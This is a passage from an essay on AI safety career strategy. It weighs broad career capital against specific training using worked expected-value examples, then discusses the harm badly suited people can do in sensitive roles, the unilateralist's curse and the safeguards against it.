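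Linch, a commenter on the original post, doubted that steady success by ordinary standards is the right goal. More than 60% of the longtermists Linch knew who had doctorates from top universities regretted finishing them, and fairly junior people seemed to be doing much of the most important AI safety work. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant formal credentials, and that entering a field where people can reach the top quickly could be an excellent move. He agreed that AI safety research was such a field at the time, which is a large exception for anyone choosing a role in it.

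Karnofsky recommends choosing an aptitude in which few people are more in demand than you are. He thinks that how well you succeed in an aptitude mostly matters more than how important that aptitude is compared with others. People's actual results do vary that much, but the differences that can be predicted in advance are smaller, and in scientific research they would rarely make up for a twofold difference in importance. Karnofsky also says that any ranking of the aptitudes by importance would be a wild guess, which seems a better reason to choose by fit.

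### Never reaching the problem

One reader commented that the post had probably been bad for their plans, because it gave them the idea that they could "continue life as normal" while paying slightly more attention to their skills. They now thought it was better, at least for people willing to take risks, to ask what has to happen in the world and then learn the skills it requires. But they also suspected they had overcorrected and were investing too little in their own abilities.

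Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, raised the related worry that people who spend years in a job that does no obvious good may lose interest in doing good and come to care mainly about money or professional success. Karnofsky accepts that staying ready to switch is hard, because it takes savings, contact with others who care about the problem, and a willingness to give up some pay and status. He thinks someone should start looking for a way to apply an aptitude, preferably to AI, once they are very good at it, want to keep doing it and are no longer improving dramatically.

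That rule is easy to abuse, because someone comfortable in their job can always find something left to learn. A better safeguard is to set a date for applying to AI safety jobs, and to apply then even if the current job is going well.

80,000 Hours has had trouble with readers both undervaluing and overvaluing career capital. Wiblin said it first promoted career capital because new graduates were asking only how to do the most good that year. It then met readers who could already have become AI safety researchers but were planning to go into consulting to build career capital, so it began advising people to take the right job if they could get it. By February 2024, 80,000 Hours was again worried that many readers undervalued career capital. It reorganised its advice around eight sets of skills, partly because of discussions with Karnofsky.

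The two positions are now close. Karnofsky would tell someone with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, to take the AI job. If the AI job were dull and taught them little, he would tell them to take the other one. 80,000 Hours probably gives somewhat less weight to fit. *The career and the community* criticises skills-focused advice for a different reason, arguing that people often become influential through their career capital more broadly. For example, a respected official might get a minister to read a memo when an equally skilled newcomer could not.

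### A choice under uncertainty

Suppose someone can spend two years either training for one AI safety role or building a broad skill at a growing technology company. There is a 70% chance that the role will still be hiring in two years and a 50% chance that it suits them. If these are independent, both will be true 35% of the time. The good they would then do each year, in arbitrary units, is as follows:

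| Preparation | Role exists and suits them | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Specific training | 10 | 1 |
| Broad skill | 6 | 4 |

The expected values are

Specific training: 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 1 = 4.15

Broad skill: 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 4 = 4.7

The broad skill is slightly better here. Specific training is better if the chance that both conditions hold is above about 43%. If a trial project raised this person's chance of suiting the role from 50% to 80%, the chance of both would be 56%, and specific training would come out ahead, at 6.0 compared with 5.1. A short trial is therefore especially valuable just before someone specialises.

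Drift could also reverse the result. Specific training is the better choice if there is more than about a 12% chance that the person never uses the broad skill on AI safety and does no good otherwise. Assuming they do no good otherwise is harsh, since they could still donate or influence their colleagues, but the chance that they never make the hard move into AI safety seems higher than 12%.

The next table shows the effect of time. It assumes that someone with a broad skill needs a third year to learn about AI safety before they can contribute. "Fast change" means that the chance that employers will still be hiring for the role in two years is 40% instead of 70%. The totals cover all the years in which the person's work could still affect how AI turns out.

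| Situation | Specific training | Broad skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years left, slow change | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| 5 years left, slow change | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 years left, fast change | 50.4 | 74.8 |
| 5 years left, fast change | 8.4 | 8.8 |

A shorter horizon favours specific training because the extra year uses up a larger share of the time left, while faster change favours the broad skill because the target is more likely to disappear. People who expect AI to advance very quickly should expect both a shorter horizon and faster change, and the two effects nearly cancel in the last row.

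Such a person might do better to spend much less time preparing for a specific role. Suppose three months of training gives them only 6 units a year in the role instead of 10. Even with fast change, there is roughly a 90% chance that a role hiring today will still be hiring in three months. Over five years, this option is worth about 15 units, much more than either two-year plan, provided they can keep adapting once they have the job.

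### How the time left affects the choice

In an interview in May 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours described three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, scaling becomes too expensive and progress stalls, perhaps for decades. He thinks more time strengthens the case for building career capital and exploring.

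Todd argues that students, at least, need not plan only for the fastest scenario, even if they believe it is the most dangerous, because they may not graduate before it happens. Ten years of working their way up in government might make them 10 or 100 times as able to help, so they may do more good by preparing for the second scenario. People with established careers have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the next few years.

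If a person's impact is their ability to help multiplied by the value of each contribution, the best time to act is when their ability stops growing fast enough to make up for the fall in value as the field fills up. Todd says the best year is where the rising curve for ability crosses the falling curve for value, which isn't quite right because the crossing point depends on the units.

For example, suppose a student's ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, while the value of a contribution falls by 20% a year. Their yearly impact would be 1 now, 1.6 after one year, 1.92 after two, and about 2.05 after three or four, then start to fall. If the value of contributions fell by 40% a year, their best year would be next year. At the 20% decline, an experienced person who starts at 5 and improves at the same rate would do best to act now, because their impact would fall from 5 to 4.8 if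 they waited a year.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours said that the decision to do a doctorate in machine learning doesn't depend much on when a person expects advanced AI. That is harder to defend now. A five-year doctorate begun this autumn would finish in 2031, and Todd mentions that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. A doctorate may still be worth starting, because students can do useful research before they graduate, but its value would depend much more on the work done in the first two years than on the degree.

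### The work employers expect to need

MATS Research divides people in AI safety into three broad types. Iterators run experiments quickly on existing research agendas. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help other people produce more, for example by managing projects or turning technical findings into policy.

In interviews in late 2025, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators. But most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the daily experimental work. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, particularly in governance.

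Employers may be wrong about what they will need. When a commenter asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, the new report's author said nobody had formally checked. His impression was that the three types still made sense, but that AI companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste. He also noted that most organisations have a single Connector as their founder, and everyone else iterates on that person's agenda. Connectors could therefore become much more valuable without many jobs opening for them. If AI does the work of ten Iterators, a group may still need only one or two people to set its direction.

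The history of automation gives some reason to expect that when part of a job is automated, demand for the remaining human tasks will rise before it falls. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the average number of clerks in an American bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. Clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Their numbers fell only after online banking let customers avoid branches.

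Something similar may be happening in software. Todd said in May that engineers who direct several AI agents feel busier because the agents produce code faster than people can review it. 80,000 Hours reports signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior engineers, while senior employment and average wages have risen.

If AI can run most experiments, the hard part of research will be choosing which ones to run and noticing when the results are wrong. 80,000 Hours expects research taste to become more valuable, partly because it is hard to train AI on judgements whose quality takes years to show. Setting an organisation's strategy and founding a company also depend on such judgements. People may also keep some jobs for reasons other than ability, such as the need for someone to take legal responsibility for a decision.

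AI safety researchers may not get the two good decades that bank clerks had. Todd gives the example of an AI system that can do 0.5% of a job this year and improves eightfold each year. It would do 4% next year, 32% the year after and nearly everything the year after that. The numbers are illustrative, but someone who picks a four-year course because AI is bad at the work today could easily finish after AI has become good at it.

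Aptitudes can lose value, just as paths can. In 2021, Karnofsky thought AI companies' demand for software engineers might be growing and suggested coding bootcamps as a way in. 80,000 Hours says its old advice to learn to code worked out well for people who followed it, but that it is much less clear whether people should learn to code now. Information security has held up better. Karnofsky quoted a forecast that there would probably be dozens of security roles focused on global catastrophic risks within ten years, and security skills are now in heavy demand at leading AI companies.

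Automation also creates a training problem. People acquire research taste partly by running many experiments and seeing which ones were a waste of time. If employers stop paying juniors to run experiments, fewer people will get that practice. Newcomers can partly make up for this by letting AI do the routine work, running more small projects, and writing down beforehand why each one seems worth doing. Reviewing those reasons afterwards with a mentor should teach them more about taste than writing all the code by hand.

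80,000 Hours recommends skills that are quick to learn relative to their value and transfer easily between jobs, and considers eight years of medical school a much riskier investment than it used to be. It also expects specialised skills that other people learn slowly to gain the most value. These recommendations conflict for most people, because a skill that everyone can learn quickly won't stay scarce, but someone with a head start can follow both. For example, a network administrator might learn to protect AI models in six months, while a historian would need years.

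### How far skills transfer

The case for broad skills assumes that people can take them from one job to another. Labour economists have tested this by studying wages. In 2009, Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii found that five years in an occupation raised American workers' wages by 12% to 20%. Once they accounted for this effect, time with the same employer or in the same industry mattered relatively little. That suggests an accountant could move from a shipping company to an AI safety charity without losing much of the value of their experience.

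Experience can also remain useful when people change occupations. In a 2010 study of German workers, Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg found that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, especially as they gain experience. Skill at particular tasks accounted for up to about half of wage growth. Technology changed more slowly for these workers, but the basic finding should apply to AI safety because it concerns people's skills rather than the purpose of their work.

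It supports a narrower version of Karnofsky's claim. Someone who runs training programmes for a hospital could probably run a fellowship, since both jobs involve selecting people, keeping to a timetable and dealing with unhappy participants. The tasks called "research" have much less in common. A historian who moves into interpretability may keep the habit of checking sources but must learn almost everything else. Even management varies with the setting. A manager who knows how to improve processes at a company of 50,000 may never have set up payroll for ten people.

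Wiblin objected that knowledge of a field and its people is also a skill, and often decides who gets hired. Karnofsky replied that this depends on the job. An adviser on AI policy will eventually need to know a lot about AI, though they could start by advising on something else. A manager may need to know much less. Karnofsky has also seen biologists and physicists become excellent AI scientists surprisingly fast. He thinks that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would have spent those years on methods that turned out not to be very useful.

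Todd's experience suggests the opposite. He almost wishes he had moved into AI in 2015 or 2016, because people who did are now often senior in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments. Both men reason mostly from people they know, and they are much more likely to know the ones who succeeded. Karnofsky admits that it is hard to have well-supported beliefs about career choice.

Jess Whittlestone's career changed direction. She studied philosophy and was most interested in the philosophy of mind, then joined the Behavioural Insights Team to work on evidence-based policy. From there she moved into AI ethics and policy, and she later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. With each move, she kept some of her earlier tasks, such as assessing evidence or advising on policy, and took on a new subject.

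Todd thinks people with no background in AI can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, though he warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. He advises them to learn the basics, talk to people at organisations they might join, apply widely, and produce something they can show to employers. If they get no offers, he suggests spending one or two years building a useful skill in any field that teaches it. The web designer Marais was still looking for paid work after six months, which shows that two months is optimistic even for someone with skills that people in the field say it needs.

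How much AI safety employers value outside experience depends on the role. To build safety measures into products, AI companies want senior engineers who can reduce harmful answers without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. People usually develop these skills over years in industry, and the companies often fill these posts internally. Governance employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't understand how agencies and legislatures work, and that people can't learn this from reading alone. A few years at a software company or in a legislator's office could therefore be the most direct preparation for those jobs. The same experience would be less useful to someone who wants to lead safety research, because employers hiring for that role rely most on references from researchers they already trust.

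## Harm from badly suited people in sensitive roles

In the cases discussed so far, a poorly suited person usually just does less good than others would, or keeps someone better out of the role. In some jobs, though, poor work can leave things worse than if the role had stayed empty. Multiplying role value by personal fit can't capture this harm, because fit is measured by productivity, which never falls below zero.

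For these jobs, it helps to estimate the possible gain and the possible loss separately:

expected value = chance of success × gain − chance of serious harm × loss.

Suppose success in a sensitive policy post is worth 40 units, serious harm is worth −60, and any other result is worth 0. Each of the three people below could instead take a safe job worth 5.

| Person | Chance of success | Chance of serious harm | Expected value of the policy post |
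|---|---|---|---|
| Well suited | 40% | 5% | 16 − 3 = 13 |
| Average | 25% | 10% | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Poorly suited | 10% | 20% | 4 − 12 = −8 |

The policy post is easily the best choice for the well-suited person and slightly worse than the safe job for the average one. For the poorly suited person, it is worse than doing nothing. The usual method of multiplying the role's value by the person's relative success rate would have hidden this harm. The role's value is 4, and the poorly suited person succeeds 0.4 times as often as the average one, so multiplying gives 1.6 instead of −8. The method also gives too low a value for the well-suited person, 6.4 instead of 13.

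Few people know how well suited they are. Someone who could be either well suited or poorly suited should prefer the policy post to the safe job only if they are at least 62% sure of being well suited. A high opinion of their own judgement isn't enough to justify that confidence, because self-ratings correlate only weakly with performance.

The simplest advice in 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is to rule out any option that might do great harm and choose the best of the rest. That would be right for two of these three people, but the well-suited one would forgo 8 units. 80,000 Hours accepts that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides, and says people who already have the skills, training and contacts to manage the risks may be the right people to pursue those options.

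It also thinks the danger varies a lot between fields. Global health is fairly safe because it is large and respected and its results are often measurable. AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves groups with conflicting interests.

### How the harm happens

A policy advocate can discredit a good position by arguing for it badly. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. It is unclear whether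 the episode changed anyone's mind about AI safety.

An older case, from 1847, did more damage. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis realised that handwashing could save patients' lives, and infections on his unit fell sharply. According to 80,000 Hours, his hospital came to regard him as a crank after a series of miscommunications and quarrels, and demoted him. Doctors there stopped washing their hands, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. His colleagues surely deserve much of the blame, but the case suggests that being right about the science doesn't make someone a good advocate for it.

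80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says government jobs carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance work, partly because reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting a bad think-tank report. An official might tie AI safety to one political camp, suppress a very beneficial technology, or give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

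Funders rarely publish their mistakes, so claims about the harm done by badly suited grantmakers rest mostly on argument rather than documented cases. A grantmaker who can't follow the technical details might fund work that makes AI systems more capable because the application calls it safety research. One who is too suspicious might turn down a good project, and other funders might then assume the rejection was justified. Because the field has so few grantmakers, one person's blind spot could affect many projects.

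Security lapses are dangerous because nobody can take back a stolen model. An engineer who gives a contractor too much access may do more harm than they could make up for in years of good work. This too is an argument rather than a documented case. People in other roles can also leak sensitive information. 80,000 Hours warns that a newcomer who learns how someone could misuse a technology may want to raise the alarm, and so draw the idea to the attention of people who would use it.

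A bad manager can make a good team less productive. Suppose a manager of eight researchers makes each of them 10% more productive but is so unpleasant that two leave and nobody replaces them. The team now does the work of 6.6 people instead of 8. Conflict can also harm the wider field, because people don't want to join a field where everyone is fighting. In a 2018 talk, Dalton and Vollmer described how Intentional Insights, an organisation that wanted to join the effective altruism community, did a lot of spammy marketing, and senior staff elsewhere had to put aside their own work to try to persuade it to stop.

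In research that speeds up dangerous capabilities, a well-suited person may do more harm than a badly suited one. If impact is a role's value multiplied by personal fit, someone with a fit of 2 in a role with a value of −5 does 10 units of damage. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) warns of a very real danger that most roles at leading AI companies bring powerful AI closer before adequate safeguards exist. It says safety research, security and some governance roles are much more likely to be beneficial. But even in these roles, helpful and harmful work can be hard to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

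Warnings can have the same effect. Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom was not a poor fit for writing about AI, so choosing suitable people can't prevent every harm of this kind.

An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities can do harm if people believe a mistaken report that a model is safe. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the evaluator misses 4 of them. If the developer would have kept strict safeguards on all 100 but drops them for every model the evaluator clears, the evaluator's mistakes leave 4 dangerous models without safeguards. If the developer would have released all 100 without safeguards, the same evaluator has caught 6 dangerous models. Whether a mediocre evaluator is better than none therefore depends on what the developer would do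 without a report, which anyone considering such a job could ask the developer.

### The unilateralist's curse

One person's mistake is enough to cause some harms. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin introduced wild rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. If several people can each act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone, so a group of well-meaning people will take harmful steps too often.

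Suppose *N* people are considering a harmful step, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. Then

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the same decision, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 60 people, the chance is 95%.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same report, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would be only 5%. People in AI safety read many of the same things, so the true figure for them is probably in between. But shared errors also make colleagues' second opinions less useful.

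One badly suited person can greatly increase the chance that someone acts. If all 20 people had good judgement and a 1% chance of error each, that chance would be 18%. If one of them had a 50% chance of error instead, it would be 59%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information before deciding and setting a higher bar for acting. A careful bidder at an auction similarly offers less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the one who guessed too high. In one version of the model, where the true values of possible actions and people's errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two people is to act only if their estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold rises to 1. The rule works only if everyone follows it and knows roughly how many others could act.

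The group can also decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a step. Suppose a grant needs approval from all five reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a good project is harmful. At least one will block it 41% of the time. Dalton and Vollmer recommend a majority vote over a unanimous one for this reason.

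### Safeguards

Discretion, judgement and willingness to be corrected seem to matter most in sensitive roles. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* lists similar traits for policy work (judgement, caution and willingness to work with others) and says that people can get some early evidence by seeing how well they work with others in the field. A former colleague could say whether a candidate has kept a secret that would have impressed people, or dropped a favourite plan after criticism. There seems to be no data on how well such answers predict harm in AI safety, and even the best hiring methods make many errors. Limiting the damage a bad choice can do is therefore also important.

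One way to reduce this risk is to start under supervision. 80,000 Hours generally recommends spending one to three years in an area before doing high-stakes work or leading a project, and longer in very technical areas. It makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help couldn't wait a year. In policy, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advises spending the first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research instead of pushing a specific proposal.

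Supervision matters because the earlier advice to try a job as a test can fail in a sensitive role. Suppose someone is equally likely to be well or poorly suited to the policy post, would find out within a year, and could then spend the other nine years of a ten-year career in the safe job. If harm is spread evenly over the ten years, taking the post is worth 8.4, compared with 5 for the safe job. But if all the harm comes in the first year, taking the post is worth only 3, because leaving doesn't undo the damage. A supervisor who caught three-quarters of the errors would raise that value to 8.6, before counting the supervisor's time.

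Another safeguard is to ask people who know the area. 80,000 Hours advises dropping a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people still think it would do significant harm. People who merely find the project unimpressive shouldn't count towards that minority.

This is stricter than a majority vote. Suppose ten advisers each have a 20% chance of wrongly calling a good project harmful and a 60% chance of recognising a harmful one:

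| Rule | Good projects stopped | Harmful projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if at least three object | 32% | 99% |
| Stop if at least six object | under 1% | 63% |

The stricter rule makes sense for publishing a method that terrorists could use, but it would be a poor rule for starting a reading group, where the worst outcome is some wasted time.

Advice helps only if people act on it. In the 2018 talk, Vollmer admitted asking for a lot of feedback and then carrying on with the original plan. The speakers suggested taking a week or two to absorb criticism, and sending advisers a one-page summary to save them time.

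Choosing reversible steps also helps. A researcher unsure whether a result is dangerous can show it privately to two specialists before publishing, and a new charity can hire three people before it hires thirty. 80,000 Hours learned this from its early publicity, which promoted earning to give. The organisation wasn't confident that earning to give was the best option, but promoted it because media coverage was easy to get. Many people still think earning to give is its top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary.

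### The case against too much caution

80,000 Hours admits that the people most likely to follow this kind of advice are the cautious ones, who need it least. Suppose 60 careful people and 40 careless ones are considering a sensitive job. If a warning puts off half of the careful people but only a tenth of the careless ones, 30 careful and 36 careless people remain. The careless share has risen from 40% to about 55%, so an employer who can't tell the two groups apart is more likely to hire someone careless.

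Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is a bad reason for general caution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything already hold people back. It recommends arguing from specific harms instead of a general rule of deference. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include the doctor Semmelweis, whom 80,000 Hours presents as a warning about poor communication.

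Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such successes better than the failures, and that scientists now face less pressure to conform than they once did.

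Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters most where no later stage exists to catch mistakes, especially for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups. In the paper's contrasting example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. By the same test, the curse matters more within AI safety for a security setting that nobody else will check than for a draft that three colleagues will review.

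Advocates can also do harm by staying silent. Transformer argues that because AI safety advocates worked largely behind the scenes, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled the gap. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* says that fear of a backlash can't justify doing no advocacy. That seems right, but its claim that bipartisan advocacy is harmless is too strong, because an advocate who talks to both parties can still mislead them.

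In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Transformer reports Leicht's worry that a badly run movement could ruin the field's credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. This is mainly a dispute about strategy. If Leicht is right that the whole approach is harmful, a talented organiser who succeeded could make things worse.

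Leaving a post empty also loses value. In the first example, an empty policy post produces nothing, while an average person would produce 4 units. Stepping aside is even worse if the job then goes to someone careless. If the average person takes the safe job and the poorly suited one gets the policy post, the two jobs together produce 5 − 8 = −3, compared with 4 if the average person takes the policy post and nobody does the safe job. So before withdrawing, a conscientious candidate with doubts should tell the employer about them and ask who else might take the job.
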